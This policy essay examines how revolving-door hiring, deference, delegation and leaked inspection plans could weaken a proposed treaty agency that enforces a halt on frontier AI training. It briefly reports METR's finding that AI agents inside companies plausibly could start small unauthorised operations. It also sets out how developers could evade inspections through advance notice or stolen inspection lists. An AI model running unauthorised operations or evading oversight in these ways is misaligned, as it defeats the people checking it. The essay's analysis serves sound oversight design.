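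Credit rating analysts work for private companies, but they also judge firms that might hire them. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left to join a company whose debt they had rated. They compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same company. If an analyst's rating of the future employer rose relative to the others, a real improvement in the company's finances could not easily explain it, because the other agencies would have noticed that improvement too.

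The departing analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers. Cornaggia and colleagues found no sign that the analysts did the same for other companies they covered, which suggests they were not simply lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at about a tenth of the normal spread in ratings.

Insurance commissioners' work is closer to what a treaty agency would do, because they decide whom to inspect. In a financial examination, a team of auditors visits an insurer and checks whether its accounts are accurate. The visits last eight months on average, and the insurer pays for them. States should examine every insurer at least once every five years, but the commissioner can order an examination sooner and decides what happens afterwards.

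Tenekedjieva found that commissioners who later joined the industry carried out 9% fewer examinations a year than those who did not. They were 13.6% less likely to order an early examination, as commissioners do when an insurer looks troubled. Their examinations were 7% less likely to lead to corrections in the insurer's published accounts, and the gap was larger for big insurers, which were the most likely future employers. They did not compensate with other penalties. During the 2008 financial crisis, according to Tenekedjieva, insurers in the states they supervised overstated their capital by up to $6 billion, or 10%.

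In their last year these commissioners ordered more examinations, although the results were still less likely to hurt the insurer. Tenekedjieva suggests that they used these examinations to introduce themselves to potential employers. If so, counting examinations would have made them look stricter just as they prepared to leave.

Some of the difference may come from the kind of person a business-friendly governor appoints. But this cannot easily explain why the same group became stricter after states tightened their limits on commissioners' later employment.

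### Officials who were tougher before they left

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, often leave for firms that defend companies against it. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases that the SEC filed between 1990 and 2007 over misleading accounts. About 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms by the end of the data.

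They measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal prosecutors also took up the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who left for firms specialising in SEC defence had been tougher on all three measures. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28% higher damages in the lawyer's earlier SEC cases. This makes commercial sense, since a firm that defends clients against the SEC wants lawyers who know how to build strong cases against them.

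Some outcomes, however, were weaker when the lawyer worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined a firm that already employed many SEC alumni.

A larger problem is that the SEC does not publish the cases it investigated and then dropped. A lawyer who wanted to do a firm a favour could have made sure that no case was brought, and deHaan and colleagues could not have observed this directly. They looked for indirect signs and found none. Still, the commissioners in Tenekedjieva's study did much of their damage by not ordering examinations, and an AI inspector could do the same.

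Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. They reasoned that if banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should leave for the private sector during a crackdown. Instead, more left in periods and states with heavy enforcement, and even more people joined the regulators.

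Lucca and colleagues prefer the "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which regulators learn the rules and then sell that knowledge. They also admit that their test is naive. Total staff flows cannot show whether a particular examiner helped a particular bank, and banks under pressure may hire former regulators simply because they need help to comply.

In their data, the best-educated regulators left soonest. About 88% of the people who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with only 64% of those who started two decades later. Any technical agency could have similar trouble keeping staff, and an AI agency would be competing with richer employers for scarcer skills.

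In *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), Elisabeth Kempf summarises her research on 245 Moody's analysts and 24,406 credit ratings. About 27% of the analysts later joined investment banks. They had rated more accurately than their colleagues, which suggests that banks hire analysts for ability. On average they were no worse at rating their future employers' securities, but according to ProMarket, their performance on those securities began to deteriorate in their last year at Moody's.

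Duchin and colleagues found that officials who had worked in business both before and after leading an agency issued more rules and enforced them more strictly than other agency heads. Their rules were also more complicated, which could mean that they were competent or that they were making their own expertise more valuable. Presidents may also choose people with business experience for the busiest agencies.

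### Reconciling the results

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because several of the favourable studies measure how officials treated everyone, while the patent study and Cornaggia and colleagues compare an official's treatment of one future employer with a benchmark. An official can be good at the job and still favour a single firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann also found hints of this. Patents from examiners who later joined law firms received 6 to 9% more citations than those from their colleagues, except where a future or potential employer was involved. An AI agency that checked only whether its departing inspectors were competent would miss this favouritism.

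The likely employer also matters. Companies pay SEC defence firms because the SEC is dangerous, so those firms have nothing against a tough prosecutor. Insurers, however, would rather not face tough examinations. A frontier developer that hired an inspector would be in the insurers' position, so the insurance evidence is the best guide here, even though the effects are fairly small. Tenekedjieva offers a different explanation, that American states regulate insurance and state regulators tend to be softer than federal ones. It is hard to say whether an international agency would be more like a state regulator or a federal one.

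CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also shows that research findings on whether the revolving door is good or bad vary by agency or department. Most of this evidence is American, and none of it concerns AI.

Researchers have studied recruits from industry much less than departing staff. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) regard the research on departing SEC staff as inconclusive and worry more about the people who run the SEC's divisions, who may bring an industry's outlook with them. This would be hard to detect by comparing cases, because if a division head makes everyone a little more sympathetic to developers, nobody in the division will stand out.

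### What former officials do for their new employers

Officials can do favours for a company while in office and still be useful to it after they leave. Emery and Faccio found in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* that firms appoint between 10.3% and 28.9% more former regulators after a large increase in their exposure to regulation. The firms may need advice on how to obey the rules or help in getting round them.

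There is evidence that financial firms hire former regulators for their expertise, and also that these hires bring lenient treatment. Shive and Forster examined 994 listed financial firms in 2017 and found that 31% had a former financial regulator on the board or in senior management. Firms that hired such people then reduced their risks, as one would expect if they wanted the expertise. But an earlier version of Emery and Faccio's work, cited by Tenekedjieva, found that firms with former federal regulators paid less in fines while committing more wrongdoing, which suggests that better behaviour does not explain the lower fines.

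Former regulators often have contact with their old agency. According to Chicago Booth, the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog, counted 789 notices in five years from former SEC staff who intended to represent clients before the SEC, some filed within days of leaving. The count does not measure what they achieved.

A former agency official could tell a developer which colleagues are sceptical of medical carve-outs, what evidence persuades them, and how close a training run can get to a threshold before anyone asks questions. In the worst case, the official might know where inspectors planned to go next. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, so the draft treaty's ban on carrying data out of a facility would not protect it.

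### Why safety judgements are harder to score

Patent examiners and credit analysts are convenient to study because they sign many similar decisions whose results become visible later. The patent office also assigns applications to examiners roughly at random. Researchers can compare a credit analyst's rating with other agencies' ratings of the same company, and later with whether the company defaulted.

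An AI agency might rule on a few dozen exemptions a year, no two alike. Later events would rarely show whether an approval had been sound, and researchers would not see most of the records because the agency would keep them secret.

The agency would make too few decisions for a study like Tabakovic and Wollmann's to detect bias reliably in its early years. Their smallest estimate was a gap of 8.5 percentage points on a base of 63%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 475 decisions on officials' future employers and another 475 on other firms. If the agency made 50 of each kind a year and assigned them at random, this would take more than nine years. A lack of evidence for bias during the first decade would therefore be very weak evidence that there was none.

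The draft treaty provides for second opinions on the larger lawful training runs, which need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. If each inspector recorded a verdict before talking to the other, the agency would have a benchmark similar to the one Cornaggia and colleagues used. It could then check whether an American inspector who later joined an American developer had been approving runs that the Chinese inspector wanted to stop. National rivalry would make this comparison less reliable, because a Chinese inspector may object to American runs for reasons unrelated to safety. The agency would learn more by comparing the American inspector's verdicts on the future employer with the same inspector's verdicts on its competitors.

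The agency could also give its staff fake applications containing deliberate flaws and vary the company name on them. This would measure favouritism directly, although staff might recognise a fake because the field has so few real projects.

### Recent moves in Britain and the United States

People already move between frontier developers and the public bodies that fund, advise on or test AI. None of these bodies has the powers of the proposed agency. The cases below show how governments handle such moves, but none is evidence that anyone improperly influenced a decision.

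Matt Clifford wrote the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. At the start of September 2026, he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, handling its dealings with governments outside North America. He intended to keep the ARIA post. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government department had reviewed the overlap and approved measures to manage it.

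The arrangement lasted five days. On 7 September Clifford announced that he would step down from ARIA so that the new job would not distract from its work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Both accounts could be true. MPs have asked to see the department's assessments.

ARIA does not regulate Anthropic, so Clifford could not have softened inspections of the company. But he would have been representing it to governments while chairing a public body for one of them. There is no report that he used either position to benefit the other. The department's approval did not settle MPs' objections, because they had not seen the reasoning behind it. If the assessments had been public from the start, MPs could at least have debated whether the safeguards were good enough.

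Jade Leung moved the other way, from governance work at OpenAI to what is now the UK AI Security Institute. She became its chief technology officer and later also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would give up both full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons. She would stay on as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

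Leung knew a frontier developer from the inside, worked for the British government for several years, and did not leave to join another developer. The government credits her with a leading part in setting up the institute and building its technical research. A ban on recruits from industry would have prevented the institute from hiring her. Her move raises a fair question about how the institute divided up any work on OpenAI's models, but the same question applies to every technical recruit with that background.

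In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, the American testing centre, but dropped him within days. ABC News describes this as a firing. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce Department official says the department decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still being hired.

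The Washington Post reported a more specific reason, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats. The White House had realised that Burns used to work for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration at the time. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

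If the Post is right, this was a political objection to one company and had little to do with preventing capture. A conflict-of-interest rule would have treated Burns's time at OpenAI as seriously as his time at the other company. Nobody has alleged that Burns favoured either company, and he had little time to do so. An international agency could face the same problem if the US or Chinese government rejected candidates because of a dispute with the companies they used to work for.

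The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months. The head of the centre's parent institute took over as acting director. A body that loses two directors in a few months will find it harder to stand up to developers, whatever the directors' backgrounds.

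Moves from government to AI companies attract more suspicion. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The institute had tested one of Anthropic's models while she led it. The Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog, keeps a list of such moves in Beaty's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). A companion piece, Dardari's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), argues that the industry uses these hires to obtain lax regulation and lucrative contracts.

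That may be so, but a list of names is not enough to show it. An investigator would have to find out when the job talks began and compare how the official treated that company and its rivals before and after that date. The necessary records are not public for most AI officials. Kelly may have joined Anthropic for the same reasons as many other people, and the tests may have been proper.

### Careers during a halt

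Every study above examines an industry that was allowed to continue its main business. The proposed treaty would ban much of what frontier researchers do, which would change what agency staff could gain from leniency.

If a halt had lasted five years and developers had closed the teams that built new models, inspectors could no longer hope for a job on the next frontier model. In the patent study, the future employer's advantage fell by more than half when private hiring was weak, though 7.4 percentage points of it remained. Any advantage that developers gain as inspectors' possible future employers would probably shrink in a similar way.

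Under a halt, AI companies would make fewer job offers to agency staff than before, but a larger share of those offers would reward contacts and inside knowledge. Developers would still need people who can win exemptions, interpret the whitelist and deal with inspectors, and nobody is better qualified to do this than former agency staff.

Some staff would also have a financial stake in ending the halt. A former frontier researcher at the agency has a rare skill that is nearly worthless while the halt lasts. Suppose this person earns $200,000 a year and could earn $1 million if frontier work resumed. Ending the halt would raise their pay by $800,000 a year, which looks like a serious temptation.

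For most staff, however, it would be a weak one. If a lenient report raised the chance of the halt ending by one in a thousand, its expected value to the researcher would be $800 a year. A favour that raised the chance of an equally well-paid job at a particular company by ten percentage points would be worth a hundred times as much. The ordinary revolving door would still be the greater danger among junior inspectors, as long as such jobs existed.

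The calculation is different for the few people who would advise governments on whether it was safe to resume. Their opinion might shift the odds of resuming by five or ten percentage points, so they could gain as much as someone doing a favour for an employer. They would also have sincere reasons to hope for good news, even if no company offered them anything. People who spent their twenties trying to build powerful AI may miss the work, and may be too easily convinced that it has become safe.

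Career inspectors would have the opposite problem. Someone who has spent ten years learning to use a data centre's power readings to distinguish training from ordinary use has a skill that matters only while the ban lasts. They might therefore overrate signs of evasion, keep harmless techniques off the whitelist, or add rules that only they understand. The regulatory schooling that Lucca and colleagues describe would give them another reason to make the rules complicated.

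If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, ending a halt too late is a much smaller mistake than ending it too early. But staff whose livelihoods depend on the halt may be slow to recognise proof that someone can build superintelligence safely. Governments would know this and might start to discount the agency's warnings. Guaranteeing inspectors comparable public jobs after the halt would cost little and give them less reason to prolong it. There is no similarly simple remedy for the former researchers, because no government could match what developers would pay them.

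These pressures would also change over time. During a long halt with no end in sight, developers would have little reason to recruit, and agency staff would have little reason to please them. Once governments began to discuss lifting the ban, developers would start recruiting again, and former frontier researchers at the agency would be among the first people they approached. Those researchers would then be receiving job offers while advising on whether it was safe to resume.

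## How inspections lose independence

A developer can influence every step of an inspection without falsifying anything, so even an inspector who has no wish to work for a developer can write a report that misleads the agency. Suppose the agency suspects that a data centre is hiding an illegal training run. Someone has to select that site for inspection, decide how much warning to give, decide what the inspectors may open, choose the tests, interpret the readings, write the report and check that the operator fixes any fault.

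| Step | How the result could favour the developer when every record is genuine |
|---|---|
| Choice of site | The agency keeps returning to places where visits go smoothly |
| Notice | The operator learns the date and finishes the run before anyone arrives |
| Access | The operator closes one hall to protect trade secrets, and the inspectors accept a summary of what happens there |
| Tests | The inspectors use a test that the developer recommended and knows it will pass |
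| Interpretation | The developer's engineers offer an innocent explanation for an odd power reading, and nobody at the agency can rule it out |
| Report | "We could not check the third hall" becomes "we found no violations" |
| Follow-up | The agency extends the deadline for a correction, then extends it again |

Advance notice of inspections matters even more for AI than for most industries. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run five times the legal limit in about 14 hours, so a day's warning would give its operator enough time to finish the run before inspectors arrived.

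Small losses at each step also compound, though a reviewer who examined any single step would see little wrong with it. If friendly treatment reduced the inspection's effectiveness by a tenth at each of the seven steps, the inspection would retain 48% of its effectiveness (0.9^7).

### Deference: Japan's nuclear regulators

In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed 1,167 people. Its 2012 report called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and concluded that the plant operators had captured their regulators.

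In the early 1990s, after the United States had begun to require nuclear plants to prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission considered the same question. It told the operators that they need not plan for such a loss, then asked them to write the justification. They argued that Japan's grid rarely failed for long, which was true but did not address the risk of a wave flooding the generators. The parliamentary commission had to use its legal powers to get the documents.

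Japan's nuclear regulator was also weak at following up. After Japan tightened its earthquake guidelines in 2006, the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, told operators to check their older reactors against them. Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, postponed its final report on these checks from 2009 to 2016. The regulator knew that the plant needed strengthening but let the company decide when to do it. When the earthquake struck in 2011, TEPCO had done none of the required work on the three reactors that melted down.

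The regulators deferred to the operators. They knew less than the operators did, had publicly committed themselves to the view that the plants were safe, and let the companies settle questions they should have answered themselves. The case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the operators deliberately fought new rules through their trade federation. But the safety agency also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so the government pushed it in the same direction. Japan abolished both regulators in 2012.

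An AI agency could easily repeat the mistake of adopting a developer's justification as its own. A busy division head who thinks a training method is probably harmless might ask its developer for a memo explaining why, and file the memo as the agency's reasoning. It would be safer if staff had to write down their own reasons before reading the developer's.

### Delegation: Boeing and the 737 MAX

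The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formally delegated part of its job to Boeing, a manufacturer it regulates. Some Boeing employees act as the FAA's representatives and check that designs meet its rules, while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA does this because it could never hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. At the time of the 737 MAX, around 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

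The Boeing 737 MAX included new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

An investigation by the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee, published in September 2020, found that Boeing staff had worried in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring more scrutiny and more pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about that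 test, but none told the FAA.

Their position made it easy to stay silent. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who answered reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained. The committee considered the conflict of interest inherent in the arrangement. A panel appointed by the US transportation secretary had been more favorable that January, judging delegation a sound system that needed improvement. That view is reasonable, since accident rates had fallen for decades while delegation was in use.

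Congress kept delegation but tightened it in a law passed in December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it at the largest manufacturers, and to review new safety-critical features before delegating their approval. Managers who interfere with employees acting for the FAA face penalties. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the same law found that Boeing had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off.

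The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed that delegation for three years. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. Since September 2025 it has let Boeing issue some of those certificates again, with the company and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks.

The agency in the MIRI draft would face the same shortage of engineers. It would have to decide which changes during an approved training run were minor, and engineers may make several changes a day. The agency would be tempted to let a compliance officer at the company sort them. That officer would be making the same kind of judgement as the Boeing staff who called MCAS an extension of an old system, and like them would work for a company with a stake in the answer.

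### Leaked knowledge: KPMG's advance lists

The accounting firm KPMG obtained the inspection plans of its US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects a sample of each large firm's audits every year. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in more than half of the KPMG audits they examined in 2014.

The following year KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the Board, and Sweet brought confidential files with him, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection. According to the SEC's 2019 order against KPMG, a senior partner told Sweet that he was most valuable to the firm at that moment and would soon be less so. Jeffrey Wada, a Board employee who hoped for a job at KPMG, supplied later lists through another former Board employee whom the firm had hired. KPMG partners used the lists to review the selected audits and improve the files before the inspectors arrived.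 A partner who learned of the scheme reported it in early 2017. KPMG dismissed those involved and paid a $50 million penalty.

Carpenter and Moss would probably not call this capture, because nobody had changed the Board's policy or made its inspectors more lenient. The inspectors could do everything properly and still get a flattering result.

A developer that has a list of the runs inspectors will examine can hide violations from them. Suppose a developer carries out 200 monitored runs in a year, 10 of which break the rules. If inspectors examine 20 runs at random, they have a 66% chance of finding at least one violation. If the developer knows in advance which 20 they will examine, it can keep the forbidden work in the other 180, and the chance falls to zero.

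For routine checks, choosing sites at random on the morning of the visit would leave no advance list to steal. But the draft treaty requires both governments to approve a challenge inspection, so officials in Washington and Beijing would know about it before the inspectors set out, and a developer with a friend in either government might know too.

### Inspectors who live near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives plants less warning of inspections by keeping inspectors on site. It started posting resident inspectors to power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A typical site has at least two. They live close enough to visit at night or reach the plant quickly in an emergency, and they see ordinary working days as well as those the company has prepared for. Federal rules require the plant to give them the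 same access as its regular employees and forbid staff from telling others that an inspector has arrived.

Inspectors who see the same engineers every day may come to trust them too much, especially in a small town. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore limits a resident inspector's posting at a plant to seven years, up from five in the past. Managers also visit to check the inspectors' objectivity, and the inspectors spend time inspecting other plants.

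There is little direct evidence that long postings make nuclear inspectors more lenient. The best evidence comes from audits of factories that supply global brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Some of those factories had no doubt improved, but the comparison accounted for earlier audits, so familiarity probably explains part of the difference. However, these auditors made short visits for private clients, whereas nuclear inspectors have government careers to protect.

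Inspectors can also miss a danger because they do not know enough. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that resident inspectors had known of warning signs but had not understood what they meant. Shorter postings would have made that mistake more likely, because new inspectors know a plant less well.

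Resident inspectors would suit data centres. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices that can replace some of the visits. The agency could rotate its inspectors one at a time, so that someone who knows the building is always there to train the newcomer.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Frontier developers have recently begun to admit outsiders on terms similar to these postings. METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, has had staff inside Anthropic since October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as employee-like. The six staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian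 site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that bank regulators station inside the largest banks.

In November OpenAI agreed terms with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a defined task, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

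| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The regulator | The company | The company |
| Access | Same as regular employees, by law | Similar to employees, by agreement | On site, within an agreed scope |
| Company's power over reports | Can ask the regulator to withhold trade secrets | Can require redactions in set categories, but has no veto | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
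| Who can end the access | The regulator | The company | The company |

The bank comparison makes the AI arrangements look stronger than they are. A bank cannot dismiss its examiner, and the examiner's agency can punish the bank for what the examiner finds. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

OpenAI's version is weaker still. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the work, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to say whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect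 it. Apollo could make this public only because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Readers could not have learned of those limits from a report that only listed what the team had tested.

### What the companies can cut

Dario Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking a great deal of control, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. That fear is legitimate, and the KPMG affair shows how much confidential information a well-placed recruit can bring. But how a company trains its models may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of how dangerous they are.

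The publication terms depend on the evaluator. Anthropic told Reuters that groups it already knows decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new groups until they understand its models (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). A new evaluator therefore has the least freedom when it most needs to show that it is independent.

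METR's later report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redaction can remove. METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, under terms that let the company redact any non-public information. The report freely states the main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

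Readers learned METR's opinion but had to take much of the reasoning on trust. The new agreement for the six staff limits redactions to narrower categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, although a redacted detail of architecture could still be the most important fact. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

Interpreting the evidence is even harder, because there is no agreed standard for passing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An accountant who finds missing money knows that something is wrong, but two evaluators may read the same evidence about a model and honestly disagree. The company can then prefer the one who is less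 worried.

The MIRI draft would solve the access problem by giving the agency the right to demand code and data. But the agency could be less open than today's evaluators, because its test details would be secret by default. It could easily copy METR's practice of announcing when something is missing and whether that affected the conclusion.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no money for its risk assessments. Its *About METR* page lists foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters, along with a small contract with the EU's AI office. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, but it accepts a lot of free use of those companies' models, which it needs for both its research and its evaluations.

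The consulting firm Accenture has a different arrangement. Anthropic named it as an embedded evaluator in September and will pay for the work directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the biggest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic agrees that the money should come from a shared pool or a government, and says it is paying because no such fund exists. Accenture earns around $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business, but the loss might be harder for the managers who run this contract.

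METR does not depend on company money, but it still needs the companies' cooperation. Early in 2026 it tested models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared with it and studied private information from the four companies about how they used and monitored AI internally. Any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the project and how hard it fought redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, although a regulator would want such comparisons.

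METR still reached the unwelcome conclusion that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations of their own, though not ones that could withstand a serious effort to stop them. It stands by its findings, and the admissions make them more credible. But an evaluator can be honest about the main result and still give way on dozens of smaller points, and outsiders cannot tell how much it conceded in total.

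Friendship may also weaken independence. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would often have to stand aside. But AI safety is such a small field that a similarly strict rule might exclude most qualified inspectors.

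The nuclear example suggests that who controls the inspectors' appointment matters more than who pays for the inspections. American nuclear plants pay for their own inspections through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose or dismiss their inspectors. Anthropic, by contrast, does not pay METR but can choose or dismiss it as an inspector.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Outside audits are about to become more common. In September 2026 the leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes hiring outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic lists METR, Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, as its evaluators, and OpenAI has four assessors.

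Reuters noted that both companies choose their own reviewers, and Stanciuc reported in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Habits that form before such standards exist can be hard to change. OpenAI presents its November pilot as meeting the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers this plausible but points out that the pilot falls short of Altman's earlier promise. A company has little reason to offer a year of full access if a six-week review also counts as an outside audit.

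### One American and one Chinese inspector

The draft treaty requires both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve a monitored run. This rule relies on rivalry between the two countries rather than on inspectors keeping a professional distance from developers. A developer that had won over its own country's inspector would still have to convince the other.

A second inspector helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Let p be the chance that one inspector wrongly approves a dangerous run, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always err together. The chance that both approve is then p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is 20%, independent inspectors let through 4% of dangerous runs. At a correlation of 0.5 they let through 12%, and at 1 they let through 20%, the same as one inspector alone. Inspectors who trained in the same field,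 use the same test and hear the same explanation from the developer could easily reach 0.5. Giving the two inspectors separate equipment would probably help more than adding a third who uses the same equipment as they do.

Requiring both inspectors to sign would also block more safe runs. If each inspector independently refuses 10% of safe runs by mistake, 19% will not get both signatures. Developers in both countries would complain, and their governments would have a reason to reach an informal agreement.

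Such an understanding needs no written agreement. Suppose each government gains g when its own company gets a doubtful approval and loses l when the other country's company gets one. If g is greater than l, both gain by letting the doubtful runs through. A government that fears extinction should set l very high, since a disaster in either country would kill its own people too. But officials who handle one medical model at a time may see a definite benefit and a remote danger.

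Working closely together would help American and Chinese inspectors keep a bargain to approve training runs from each other's countries. George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel holds together best when its members can quickly see who is cheating. The inspectors would see all of each other's decisions, so if a Chinese inspector refused an American run, an American inspector could refuse a Chinese one the next week.

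Whaling is a somewhat encouraging example. Between 1948 and 1973, Soviet fleets secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported. In 1972, after governments had discussed foreign observers for years, the Soviet Union and Japan began placing observers on each other's ships. Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham, biologists who reconstructed the true catches from Soviet records, link the end of most of the illegal killing to the observers' arrival. Whales were also becoming scarce by then, which may explain part of the decline. And both countries wanted whaling to continue, so neither had much reason to complain that the rules were too generous.

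Argentina and Brazil had competing nuclear programmes, and since 1991 a joint agency has sent inspectors from each country to the other's facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects both countries, which makes a private deal between them much riskier. An AI treaty could similarly add an inspector drawn by lot from another member state. This inspector would not need a veto, because the right to send a dissent to every member would be enough to make a private deal hard to hide.

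### Competing private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, propose having private companies do much of the regulating. Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every company in the industry would have to hire a licensed regulator, which could write rules, monitor its clients and penalise violations. The government would audit the private regulators and could license several so that they compete.

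Advocates of private regulators base their case on expertise. They argue that governments write rules slowly and lack technical staff, while industry standards let people nobody elected decide questions of public value. A market could pay engineers well and reward anyone who invents a better way to check an AI system. Private regulators could also get licences to work in many countries, and governments could agree to recognise one another's tests. A treaty agency would benefit greatly from investment in checking methods because it has to find ways to tell training from ordinary use.

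But a company that can choose its regulator may choose a lenient one. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce and two co-authors, found this in 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where private garages carry out the tests under state licences. Drivers wanted a certificate, so garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they tended to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

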